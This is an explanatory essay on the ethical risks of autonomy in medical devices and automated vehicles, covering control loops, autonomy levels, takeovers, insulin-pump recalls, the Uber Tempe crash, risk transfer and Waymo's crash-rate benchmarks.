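# Ethical risks of autonomy in safety-critical cyber-physical systems: medical devices and automated vehicles

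## What is a safety-critical cyber-physical system, and what does autonomy mean in one?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software monitors a physical process, selects a response and carries it out through pumps, motors or brakes. Khargonekar and Sampath, in *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, give examples from aviation, power grids, farming, road transport and robotic surgery. Such a system is safety-critical when a wrong or missing action can injure or kill someone. Autonomy is the degree to which the system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A pump that adjusts a drug dose every five minutes has a good deal of autonomy, even if its program contains no machine learning.

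### The control loop

Control engineers describe these machines as a loop. In a car that keeps its distance from the car in front, a sensor takes a reading y, such as a camera frame. The software uses the reading to estimate the state of the process, x̂ = h(y), which here is the gap in meters. A control rule turns that estimate into a command, u = g(x̂), such as light braking, and the brakes carry it out. The gap changes, partly because of the command and partly because of what the other driver does, and the sensor takes a new reading. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on proving such systems safe, defines a closed-loop cyber-physical system by this circuit of sensing, decision, actuation and environment.

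An error in a feedback loop carries forward because the system's actions affect its next reading. If a car overestimates the gap to the vehicle ahead by ten meters, it speeds up and takes its next reading from too close. A good loop corrects most small errors within a few cycles because each new reading can reveal the last mistake. It can't correct an error this way if the error recurs in every reading, as when a camera system misjudges distance throughout a rainstorm.

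In cars, machine learning usually enters at this point. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses the example of vision-based cruise control, where only h is learned. It estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's offset from its lane. Everything downstream is classical control, which engineers have many methods for designing to withstand certain disturbances. The learned estimator has no comparable specification, and its errors can grow in rain and fog. The learned part can also be much larger. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the "controller" may include everything from perception through a model of the surroundings and planning down to low-level commands. In either case, developers fit the learned part to data gathered beforehand, which may not cover the lighting, weather and human behavior it encounters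 on the road.

### Four examples

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. Too much injected insulin can push their blood glucose dangerously low, and too little lets it climb. Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes that this lag matters most when glucose changes quickly, as it does after a meal or during exercise. Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, report that current systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, using a forecast that usually reaches 30 to 60 minutes ahead and a target between 87 and 180 mg/dL. Most use model predictive control, in which the algorithm simulates how glucose would respond to various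 doses, delivers the first step of the best plan, and repeats the process at the next reading. The MiniMed 780G uses an older method that computes the dose from how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing.

Nobody approves these doses one by one. The wearer's main job is to announce meals, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, because injected insulin acts too slowly to catch up easily if the system detects a meal only from rising glucose. (One product, the iLet, needs only a rough description of the meal.) The wearer is in effect one of the system's sensors, but *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge these entries or leave them out. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, add that the wearer must also deal with exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity and equipment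 failure. In January 2026, when they wrote, no commercial system had clearance to run without meal announcements. Open-source systems, which people with diabetes and their families first built for themselves, already offered that option.

The da Vinci surgical robot decides very little. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a leader-follower system that the surgeon controls entirely. The robot senses the surgeon's hand movements at a console, and its instruments reproduce them continuously inside the patient. The software calculates how to turn hand motion into instrument motion but makes no choices about the operation. The TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip surgery, does more on its own. Its planning software draws up a procedure to fit the patient's anatomy, the surgeon reviews it, and the robot then mills the bone by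 itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

A car with a driver-assistance system senses lane markings and nearby vehicles, and adjusts steering and speed many times a second. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for the field, describes such a system as capable of only limited detection and response. The driver must therefore supervise the whole time, notice whatever the system misses, and take over immediately when necessary.

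A driverless taxi runs the same fast loop for steering and speed, and also makes tactical choices, such as when to change lanes or whether to yield. Waymo opened the first such service in 2020, within limited areas. Riders take no part in the driving, though people elsewhere may help. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed.

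In these examples, greater autonomy does not necessarily mean more machine learning. Insulin algorithms use predictive models and fixed safety rules to dose through the night. Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots, and only two had machine-learning features in their submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Those features helped with tasks such as camera control and measurement. The robots that cut or drill on their own mostly follow a program.

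### Two scales with the same numbers

Both fields grade autonomy by numbered levels. SAE International bases its levels on how a person and the car divide two tasks. The first is the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road from moment to moment, but not choosing the destination. The second is the fallback, the response when something breaks or the car reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Lee and colleagues grade surgical robots from 1 to 5 by their ability to make decisions and take actions. The version in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* adds a level 0 for no autonomy.

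| Level | Driving: what the system does | Driving: what the person does | Surgery: what the robot does | Surgery: what the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives | Nothing on its own | Operates |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises | Moves instruments as the surgeon directs | Controls it continuously |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road and supervises | Preprogrammed actions within one task | Chooses the action and supervises |
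| 3 | The whole driving task, in set conditions | Need not watch; must take over on request | Generates a plan for the patient and carries it out | Approves the plan and watches |
| 4 | The driving task and the fallback, in set conditions | Nothing | Disputed (see below) | Disputed |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing | Whole operations | Nothing |

The autonomy levels for cars and surgical robots correspond poorly: at levels 1 and 3, the surgical robot does less on its own than the car. The driver of a level 3 car may stop watching the road, but a surgeon using a level 3 robot still supervises the cutting tool, which is closer to the job of a driver at level 2. A level 1 car holds its own speed or its own lane, while the da Vinci, a level 1 surgical robot, initiates nothing, so a car built like it would be at level 0.

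Specialists do not agree on the upper surgical levels either. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reserves level 4 for robots that complete whole procedures with minimal human intervention. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, apply it to any machine that cuts tissue in a programmed sequence under supervision, so they include laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3. They placed 42 of the 49 robots at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3, and none higher. Careful readers can therefore assign different levels to the same kind of machine, which makes it hard to base rules on those levels.

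The driving and surgical scales measure different things. The driving levels depend on who must monitor the driving and who must intervene when something goes wrong, whereas the surgical levels depend on how much of the planning and cutting the robot does. Through surgical level 3, the surgeon is still responsible for monitoring and intervening. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarizes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that, instead of assigning a single number, rates a medical device separately on generating, selecting, executing and monitoring options. That approach suits the TSolution One better, since the robot generates and executes while the surgeon selects and monitors.

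A driving level also describes what the manufacturer intends, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively identify a system's level. Under its definitions, someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still the "fallback-ready user," because the term describes what the person is supposed to be doing. SAE International also rejects the word "autonomous" for vehicles, partly because it suggests self-government and partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

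### Limits, stops and handovers

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. For a medical device, the equivalents are the patients and procedures it is meant for. A level of autonomy means little without its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, as SAE International observes, but a level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is far harder to build. Similarly, Gumbs and colleagues call the cardiac pacemaker level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved, but its task is narrow. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their levels do not capture risk, which depends on the procedure.

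When a car cannot or should not continue its trip, it needs to reach what SAE International calls the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition allows anything from a stop in the current lane to a drive back to the depot. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), thinks this is too loose. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in a live lane may be the best it can do. But the vehicle still works and the shoulder is open, so a functioning system would have reached it. Smith would call the stop in the lane attainable and the stop on the shoulder expected, and count any gap between the two as a failure of the automation. Otherwise, he argues, level 4 loses its meaning, because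 every system that can stop achieves the minimal risk condition. He admits that his approach has a drawback, since someone must draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the car.

Insulin delivery and surgery have no obvious equivalent to a car pulling over at the roadside. If an insulin pump stops, its wearer is left without insulin, and if a surgical robot stops halfway through a cut, someone has to finish the operation.

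A takeover is the transfer of control from the system to a person. At level 3 it normally begins with an alert, after which the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives on or brings the car to a safe stop. If they do neither, the vehicle may halt in its lane. SAE International distinguishes the attention this requires from monitoring, since a person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. But the level 3 user must also react to obvious faults, such as a burst tire, that may not trigger an alert. At level 2 the driver cannot count on an alert and has to notice problems themselves. At level 4 the system may delay a takeover that the person requests, for instance in a tight curve.

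A person is *in the loop* if the system needs their approval for each action, *on the loop* if they watch and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if they do neither. These labels describe a person's role at a given moment better than they describe a machine. The surgeon using a TSolution One is in the loop while reviewing the plan and on the loop during the milling. An insulin user is in the loop at dinner and out of it when asleep. A driver using assistance is on the loop throughout, and a taxi passenger is out of it. The remote assistant who identified the empty bag was in the loop for a single decision. Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes both driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

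### Acting and advising

Much medical software never acts directly on the patient. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British review, describes programs that read heart and brain scans and leave the treatment decision to a clinician. The review classes these programs as automated but not autonomous because a clinician confirms the output. It concluded that no healthcare system yet made informed decisions autonomously in complex environments. That conclusion fits poorly with a pump that doses a sleeping wearer, but the review dealt mainly with diagnostic software, console-operated robots and phone apps. SAE International similarly leaves lane-departure and blind-spot warnings off its automation scale for cars because the driver still does all the driving.

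The distinction between advising and acting holds as long as the person checks the advice. Suppose a program errs in a fraction e of cases, and the clinician catches a fraction d of those errors. Uncaught errors reach patients in e × (1 − d) of cases. For a device that acts without review, d is zero. For advice, d depends on the clinician's skill, time and independent information, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Where a stroke team has minutes to act on a scan, d could be small. If d is close to zero, the software determines the treatment even if it is labelled as advisory, and the clinician only relays its output.

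To estimate d, we need to look at cases in which the program is wrong, not at how often clinicians follow its advice overall. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a clinician who checks perfectly will agree with it 99 times and one who never checks will agree 100 times, so they differ only in the one case where the program is wrong.

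## Why do these systems raise ethical problems that other AI does not?

Most AI systems produce text, images or scores that can injure someone only if a person acts on them, whereas a cyber-physical system acts on its own output. The harm can also be permanent. A bank can reverse a loan refusal that its software made in error, but a surgeon cannot put back bone that a robot has milled away, and a collision can kill. Other AI also affects people who never agreed to its use, and one software error can reach millions of them. In cars and medical devices, these problems carry a risk of physical injury, and there is often very little time to intervene.

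### Time budgets

An error can be corrected only before harm becomes unavoidable, and the correction itself takes up some of that time. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 meters each second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by roughly 7 m/s each second, so it needs v²/2a = 27.8²/14 ≈ 55 meters to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 120 meters ahead, that leaves 65 meters, or 2.3 seconds, to recognize it and decide to brake. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 96 meters to stop, which leaves less than one second.

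In March 2018 an Uber test car with a human operator aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the timing from investigators' reports. The car hit her at 39 mph (17.4 m/s). It had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 98 meters away if its speed was constant. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and after each switch it could not use her earlier track to predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was 21 meters away and needed about 22 meters to stop under hard braking. Uber had also built in a one-second delay to filter out false alarms, and by the end of it 3.5 meters remained. Police investigators calculated that Herzberg needed another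 2.1 feet to get clear, roughly half a second's walk, and braking without the delay might have given her that time.

Insulin errors develop far more slowly than driving errors. Injected insulin takes around an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. Suppose a pump delivers so much insulin that the wearer's glucose will be dangerously low in an hour. If the sensor trails blood glucose by ten minutes and sugar takes fifteen to work, 35 minutes are left for someone to notice, provided somebody is awake. That is about 900 times the margin on the dry road. A car can brake after speeding up too much, but a pump can only stop adding insulin, so the wearer has to eat to correct the error. Surgery is closer to driving, since a cutting tool can go through a blood vessel in a fraction of a second.

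### When stopping does harm

Engineers often protect people from a faulty machine by making it stop. This works for a saw or an elevator, and it usually works for a single car. It fails when the person depends on what the machine delivers, as people with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from a pump. The pump maker Insulet warns that if a pump delivers too little insulin, prolonged high glucose can lead to ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening.

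Two recalls of the same insulin pump, the Tandem Mobi, show how a protective stop can itself be a hazard. The Mobi alerts its wearer by vibrating, and its software checks the current through the vibration motor. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes a defect that made the software falsely detect a motor failure. The pump then shut down and stopped delivering insulin, even though the vibration motor plays no part in insulin delivery. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025.

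A year later the company recalled some Mobi pumps for falsely detecting a blockage in the insulin flow. Suspending delivery does little harm when the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway. But a false detection stops insulin that would have reached the wearer, and delivery doesn't resume until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts the pump. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault by late October 2026. The count comes from the manufacturer, without a figure for how many pumps were in use, so readers can't calculate an injury rate from it.

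Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* advertises that wearers can disconnect the pump for short periods, such as for a shower or contact sports. Pumps also have an option between full automation and no insulin. During an earlier recall, Tandem told customers to switch off the automatic adjustment and let the pump run on its preset doses. This is probably the closest equivalent to an automated vehicle stopping at the roadside, though preset doses won't respond if the wearer's glucose starts to fall.

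A surgical robot that halts mid-operation leaves an anesthetized patient with an open wound, and perhaps an instrument still inside. The harm then depends on how quickly the team can withdraw the robot and finish by hand, which depends on whether the surgeon still has the skill to do so.

Stopping is not always safe on the road either. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo programs its taxis to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but many of them stopped where they were and did not move on. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian account of a Fast Company investigation, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the fire crew heading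 to the substation. Each stop may have been reasonable for the car and its passenger, but together the stopped cars blocked streets that the emergency services needed.

### Open environments and rare events

Engineers can completely describe the cell in which a factory robot works, but nobody can list in advance everything that may turn up on a city street. Waymo (2024) reports that in December 2023 one of its cars in Phoenix hit a backward-facing pickup that was being towed at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Few human drivers will ever have seen a vehicle towed this way, but most would probably have kept their distance.

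Rare events matter more to a fleet than to any one driver. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo, so a situation that arises once in a million rides will come up about every two weeks. A person who makes a thousand trips a year would encounter it about once in a thousand years. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company has expanded to 15 US cities, its cars have kept encountering situations they aren't prepared for. Some of these situations are ordinary. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) describes a recall that followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

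In medicine, a rare event is often a combination of common ones. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns software that misestimated glucose trends when the pump lost contact with its sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. Lost connections and high readings are both routine for people with diabetes, but together they could cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin.

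### One fault, many machines

The two Phoenix collisions also illustrate how one software flaw can affect every vehicle that runs the same program. Waymo's second car very likely had the same flaw as the first because it ran the same software, whereas a second human driver might have repeated the first driver's mistake but would have had a separate chance to avoid it. Newsday reports that the recall, Waymo's first, potentially covered 444 vehicles.

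Shared software can make disasters more likely even if the average number of errors stays the same. If 4,000 human drivers meet the same kind of hazard and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 40 will do so, and the number will almost never fall outside the range from 20 to 60. If 4,000 automated cars share one program with a 1% chance of being wrong about that hazard, the average is still 40, but usually no car gets it wrong and occasionally all 4,000 do. Real fleets fall somewhere between these cases because no two cars receive exactly the same sensor readings. Emergency services can plan for a steady 40 errors more easily than for a rare 4,000 at once.

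Medical devices have the same weakness. A copy of an FDA record published by RegDataLab (2025) lists 122,958 Tandem pumps recalled over one software defect, which could trigger an unexpected automatic insulin dose when the pump was used with a particular sensor. Software outside the pump can also be at fault. An update to Tandem's phone app could shut down the pump, and Cardiovascular Business reported 224 injuries in *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. FDA advised wearers to have the pump at or near full charge before going to sleep. Hesketh (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare*, a British policy review, adds that such errors can be hard to spot.

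When cars or pumps share software, a fault can affect all of them, but the company can also correct them all with one update, which no one can do for human drivers. The risk of spreading a fault gives manufacturers a strong reason to release software gradually.

### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Designers may intend a car to "drive safely and lawfully", but the specification has to settle, for example, whether the car may cross a solid center line to get around a parked van. A strict rule against crossing would hold up traffic and could cause a rear-end collision because other drivers don't expect the car to stop.

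They trace the gap to three causes. The system's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full. The system itself is complex and its behavior is hard to predict. It also takes over decisions that used to rest on human judgment, including ethical judgment, which nobody had to write down because a person was there to exercise it. They argue that the same causes produce the responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

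The Uber crash fits this account well. Uber's software predicted a pedestrian's path partly by assigning her a goal, such as reaching the other side, but Uber had not designed it to assign goals to people crossing outside a crosswalk. The specification left this out even though, as Macrae notes, Uber's test operators regularly met jaywalkers and were trained to look out for them.

Machine learning lets engineers train a system on examples of pedestrians without defining what a pedestrian is, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty. Engineers must instead show that the learned behavior matches what they meant, without a complete statement of what they meant to check it against. For example, a network may rate an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it may lower that to 26% and rate a road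 sign as more likely.

One medical example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It uses 48 measurements to sort each patient into one of 750 states, and it bases its advice only on the current state, not the patient's history. The program is intended to treat and cure the patient, but its specification is to choose actions that tend to lead to higher-scoring states. Fluid lost through sweat and breath doesn't appear in the electronic record, so the program may recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much. The advice is also difficult to test, because the surest way to evaluate it is to follow it, which could harm patients.

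The semantic gap also exists in other AI, including chatbots and the AI Clinician, which only advises. Cyber-physical systems differ because the first sign of a missing requirement in a car or a pump may be an injury.

Developers narrow the gap mainly by restricting what the system does. They confine cars to mapped districts, limit what the learned components control, and keep a person available. Burton and colleagues point out that each restriction reduces the benefit, and that in medicine the human check may be mostly a formality if busy clinicians stop questioning the advice. Burton and colleagues also considered a complete specification for urban driving impossible. Driverless taxis have since entered service in restricted areas without one, and recalls, such as the one over construction zones, have filled in some of what was missing.

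### Who bears the risk

An adult who wears an insulin pump has usually chosen it and bears most of the danger. A pedestrian hasn't agreed to the risk from an approaching driverless car, and may not know that it has no driver. Macrae describes self-driving cars that learn by trial and error on public streets as experiments that put citizens at direct risk. A sedated patient is somewhere between these two cases, because she agreed to the operation but can't notice or object to an error once it starts.

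Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that developers must justify any transfer of risk from one group to another, even when total risk falls. Suppose human drivers in a town seriously injure 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would injure 40 of each. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrian injuries would rise by a third. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve the automated cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists risk transfer among several reasons why being safer than human drivers overall is not enough.

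Small design choices can shift risk from a car's passengers to other people. For example, an automated car driving between a truck and a small car might keep closer to the small car, as many human drivers do. Menon and Alexander observe that this protects the automated car's passengers but increases the risk to people in the small car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes a similar point about second-to-second route planning, where minimizing risk as calculated from the automated car's perspective can raise it for others.

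Menon and Alexander consider risk to have been transferred to a group when the group's share of it rises, even if its absolute risk doesn't. One of their examples is a car that has fewer collisions overall but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. If collisions became rare enough, small pedestrians could still be safer than they are today, but they could object to being treated unequally. Compulsory vaccination, another example, is harder to defend to those who lose by it, because the vaccine harms a few people who might otherwise have escaped harm. Most societies accept vaccination anyway, so a transfer of risk can be justified. But people have long debated vaccination in public, whereas those exposed to an automated car are unlikely to know what principles govern its behavior. Menon and Alexander suggest that explaining those principles could be part of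 certifying the product.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what the machine replaces. An automated car usually replaces a human driver, but a diagnostic or surgical system in a remote region may provide care where there was none. A risk that would be unacceptable in a city hospital might be worth taking there.

### Autopilots and pacemakers

A skeptic can fairly object that these problems aren't new. Aircraft autopilots date from the 1910s and implanted pacemakers from 1958, and both can kill people. An aircraft can't stop in midair, people on the ground never agreed to the risk, and a design fault in a pacemaker is in every unit of that model.

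Much of the recent record supports the objection. A range check on a motor current and a badly handled gap in sensor data are ordinary programming faults of a kind that could have occurred decades ago. Some of the worst harm involved no software fault. Abbott recalled certain glucose sensors because a manufacturing fault made them read too low. *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*, a notice from the American Hospital Association, lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. The sensors could endanger wearers simply by misinforming them. The FDA warned that people who trusted the false readings might skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate.

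Older machines such as autopilots and pacemakers have a much easier environment. An autopilot flies in controlled airspace under the supervision of trained pilots, who at cruising altitude often have minutes to respond. A pacemaker reads a few electrical signals from one organ. Engineers could write down most of what these machines had to do and test them against that description. They can't do this for city driving, or for an insulin system that would have to cope with unannounced meals and exercise.

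A system with learned components can also cause harm when nothing in it has broken. Burton and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions. When they wrote, work to extend it to systems that fail while working as designed still focused on driver assistance. Learned components are harder to repair as well. Engineers can rewrite a faulty rule, but they can't fix a neural network's misclassification by correcting a single line, and retraining may change the network's behavior in situations it used to handle well.

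Learning also complicates one of the better arguments for holding designers to a high standard. Menon and Alexander note that people rarely blame a driver for a wrong split-second choice, but an engineer has plenty of time to make the equivalent choice, so the public may expect a better one. They exclude systems that keep learning after release, which they thought infeasible in the short term. But even when learning ends before release, the engineers have chosen training data and an objective, and may never have considered the case in which the car goes wrong.

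### What patients and the public say

In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what people write unprompted about medical AI. They collected about 5.8 million posts and comments from 14 medical communities on Reddit, dated January 2020 to March 2026. They used keywords and a trained classifier to narrow these to 6,514 posts about security, privacy or trust, then used a language model to sort the posts by topic. Human oversight came up in 31.6% of them, safety in about 29%, and personally identifiable information in under 2%. In a manual check of 150 posts, the model's labels were 97% accurate.

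These are shares of posts that already raised such issues, so they don't show how many patients are worried. The communities include clinicians and students, and many posts concern administrative software. Still, posts raised privacy far less often than the question of whether a clinician is still in charge, which is striking given how much attention privacy gets in debates about health data.

Hesketh's review cites a 2019 Eurobarometer poll that asked people to choose up to two areas where AI could best be used. Medical uses were the most popular choice, selected by 54% in the UK and slightly fewer across the 27 EU countries. The answers reflect people's hopes for AI more than their fears. Hesketh also finds from other polling that people are divided about autonomous systems in healthcare and mainly want AI not to replace the relationship between clinician and patient. Pedestrians have no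 such relationship with the companies whose automated vehicles they encounter.

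## How safe are the systems now in use, and what can their record prove?

Waymo's driverless taxis have the most detailed public safety record of any automated vehicle. Figures that Waymo published in September 2026 cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver through the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Insulin systems, unlike robotaxis, have gone through randomized trials, but once a medical device is on sale, the evidence consists mostly of injury reports, with no count of users from which to calculate a rate.

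### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both. Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires from companies running automated vehicles, and it counts its own miles. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Both crash counts include crashes regardless of fault, so if someone rear-ends a Waymo car at a red light, the crash still counts against Waymo.

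Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so it weights the human rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. In the data to March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.91. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.7, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 73%.

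The comparison for serious injuries has no such correction, but it rests on very few crashes. The March data imply about three, where human drivers would have had 50. Luck can't explain a gap that large, because even with only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. Classification is a bigger worry, because Waymo calls a crash serious only if the police report does, and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three unresolved cases would double the count if they proved serious.

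The reductions also differ by type of crash. These are the March figures for crashes with any injury:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 139 | 73 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideswipe and other lateral | 57 | 11 | 81% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
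| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 46 | 19 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 38 | 6 | 84% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided would have happened at intersections. Rear-end crashes fell much less, probably because an automated car has limited ability to stop other drivers from hitting it.

Peer-reviewed journals have published the benchmark method and results for the first 7.1 million miles, then for the first 56.7 million. Waymo applies the same method to later data and releases its case lists, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. But the peer-reviewed results cover only about a fifth of the miles included in the current figures.

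### Checks from outside the company

Quartz reports the usual criticisms: the cars keep to mapped city roads, severe crashes are few, and most of the analysis comes from Waymo or its partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, addressed the third criticism in July 2026 with *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports on 736 automated-vehicle crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each one, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They excluded the 78% that they judged would not have led to a call, which left Waymo with 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower,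 very close to Waymo's own figure.

In San Francisco, the choice of human benchmark makes a large difference to how safe Waymo's cars appear. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, using an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo puts it at 7.25. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference, and the weighting toward dense central streets probably explains most of the rest. The weighting seems fair, since it compares Waymo's cars with people driving downtown, where its customers are, rather than with people driving around the Bay Area. Waymo still did 76% better against the lower benchmark, but its headline reduction of 90% for the city depends heavily on that weighting being right.

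Road type is harder to correct for. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow roads are milder, and nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this. The study also included very few crashes for particular groups. It found no gain for cyclists, but that result was based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. Waymo's larger and more recent data are much more favorable.

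About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between crashes of automated and human-driven cars. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a reasonable reply, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

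The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average driver in these benchmarks is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and may be in an old car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested the effect of vehicle age with insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the newest ones, so modern equipment explains little of the difference. Nobody has a good mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less than people do doesn't make a system "safe".

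None of this evidence applies to other companies. Zoox and Tesla also say that their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to check. Jang partly avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crashes across all operators, which requires no mileage. Automated vehicles had relatively few single-vehicle crashes, and in the more serious rear-end crashes, their ratio of striking to being struck was about an eighth of that for human drivers. These comparisons don't show how often automated vehicles crash. The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one.

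### How many miles would prove fewer deaths?

Deaths are too rare for any of these methods. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Suppose that a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile. The probability that it drives N miles without a death is then e^(−λN). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

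e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/N.

If a fleet's true death rate were higher than 3/N per mile, at least one death would occur in N miles with more than 95% probability. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must therefore drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. Showing that it is twice as safe as people takes 500 million miles without a death.

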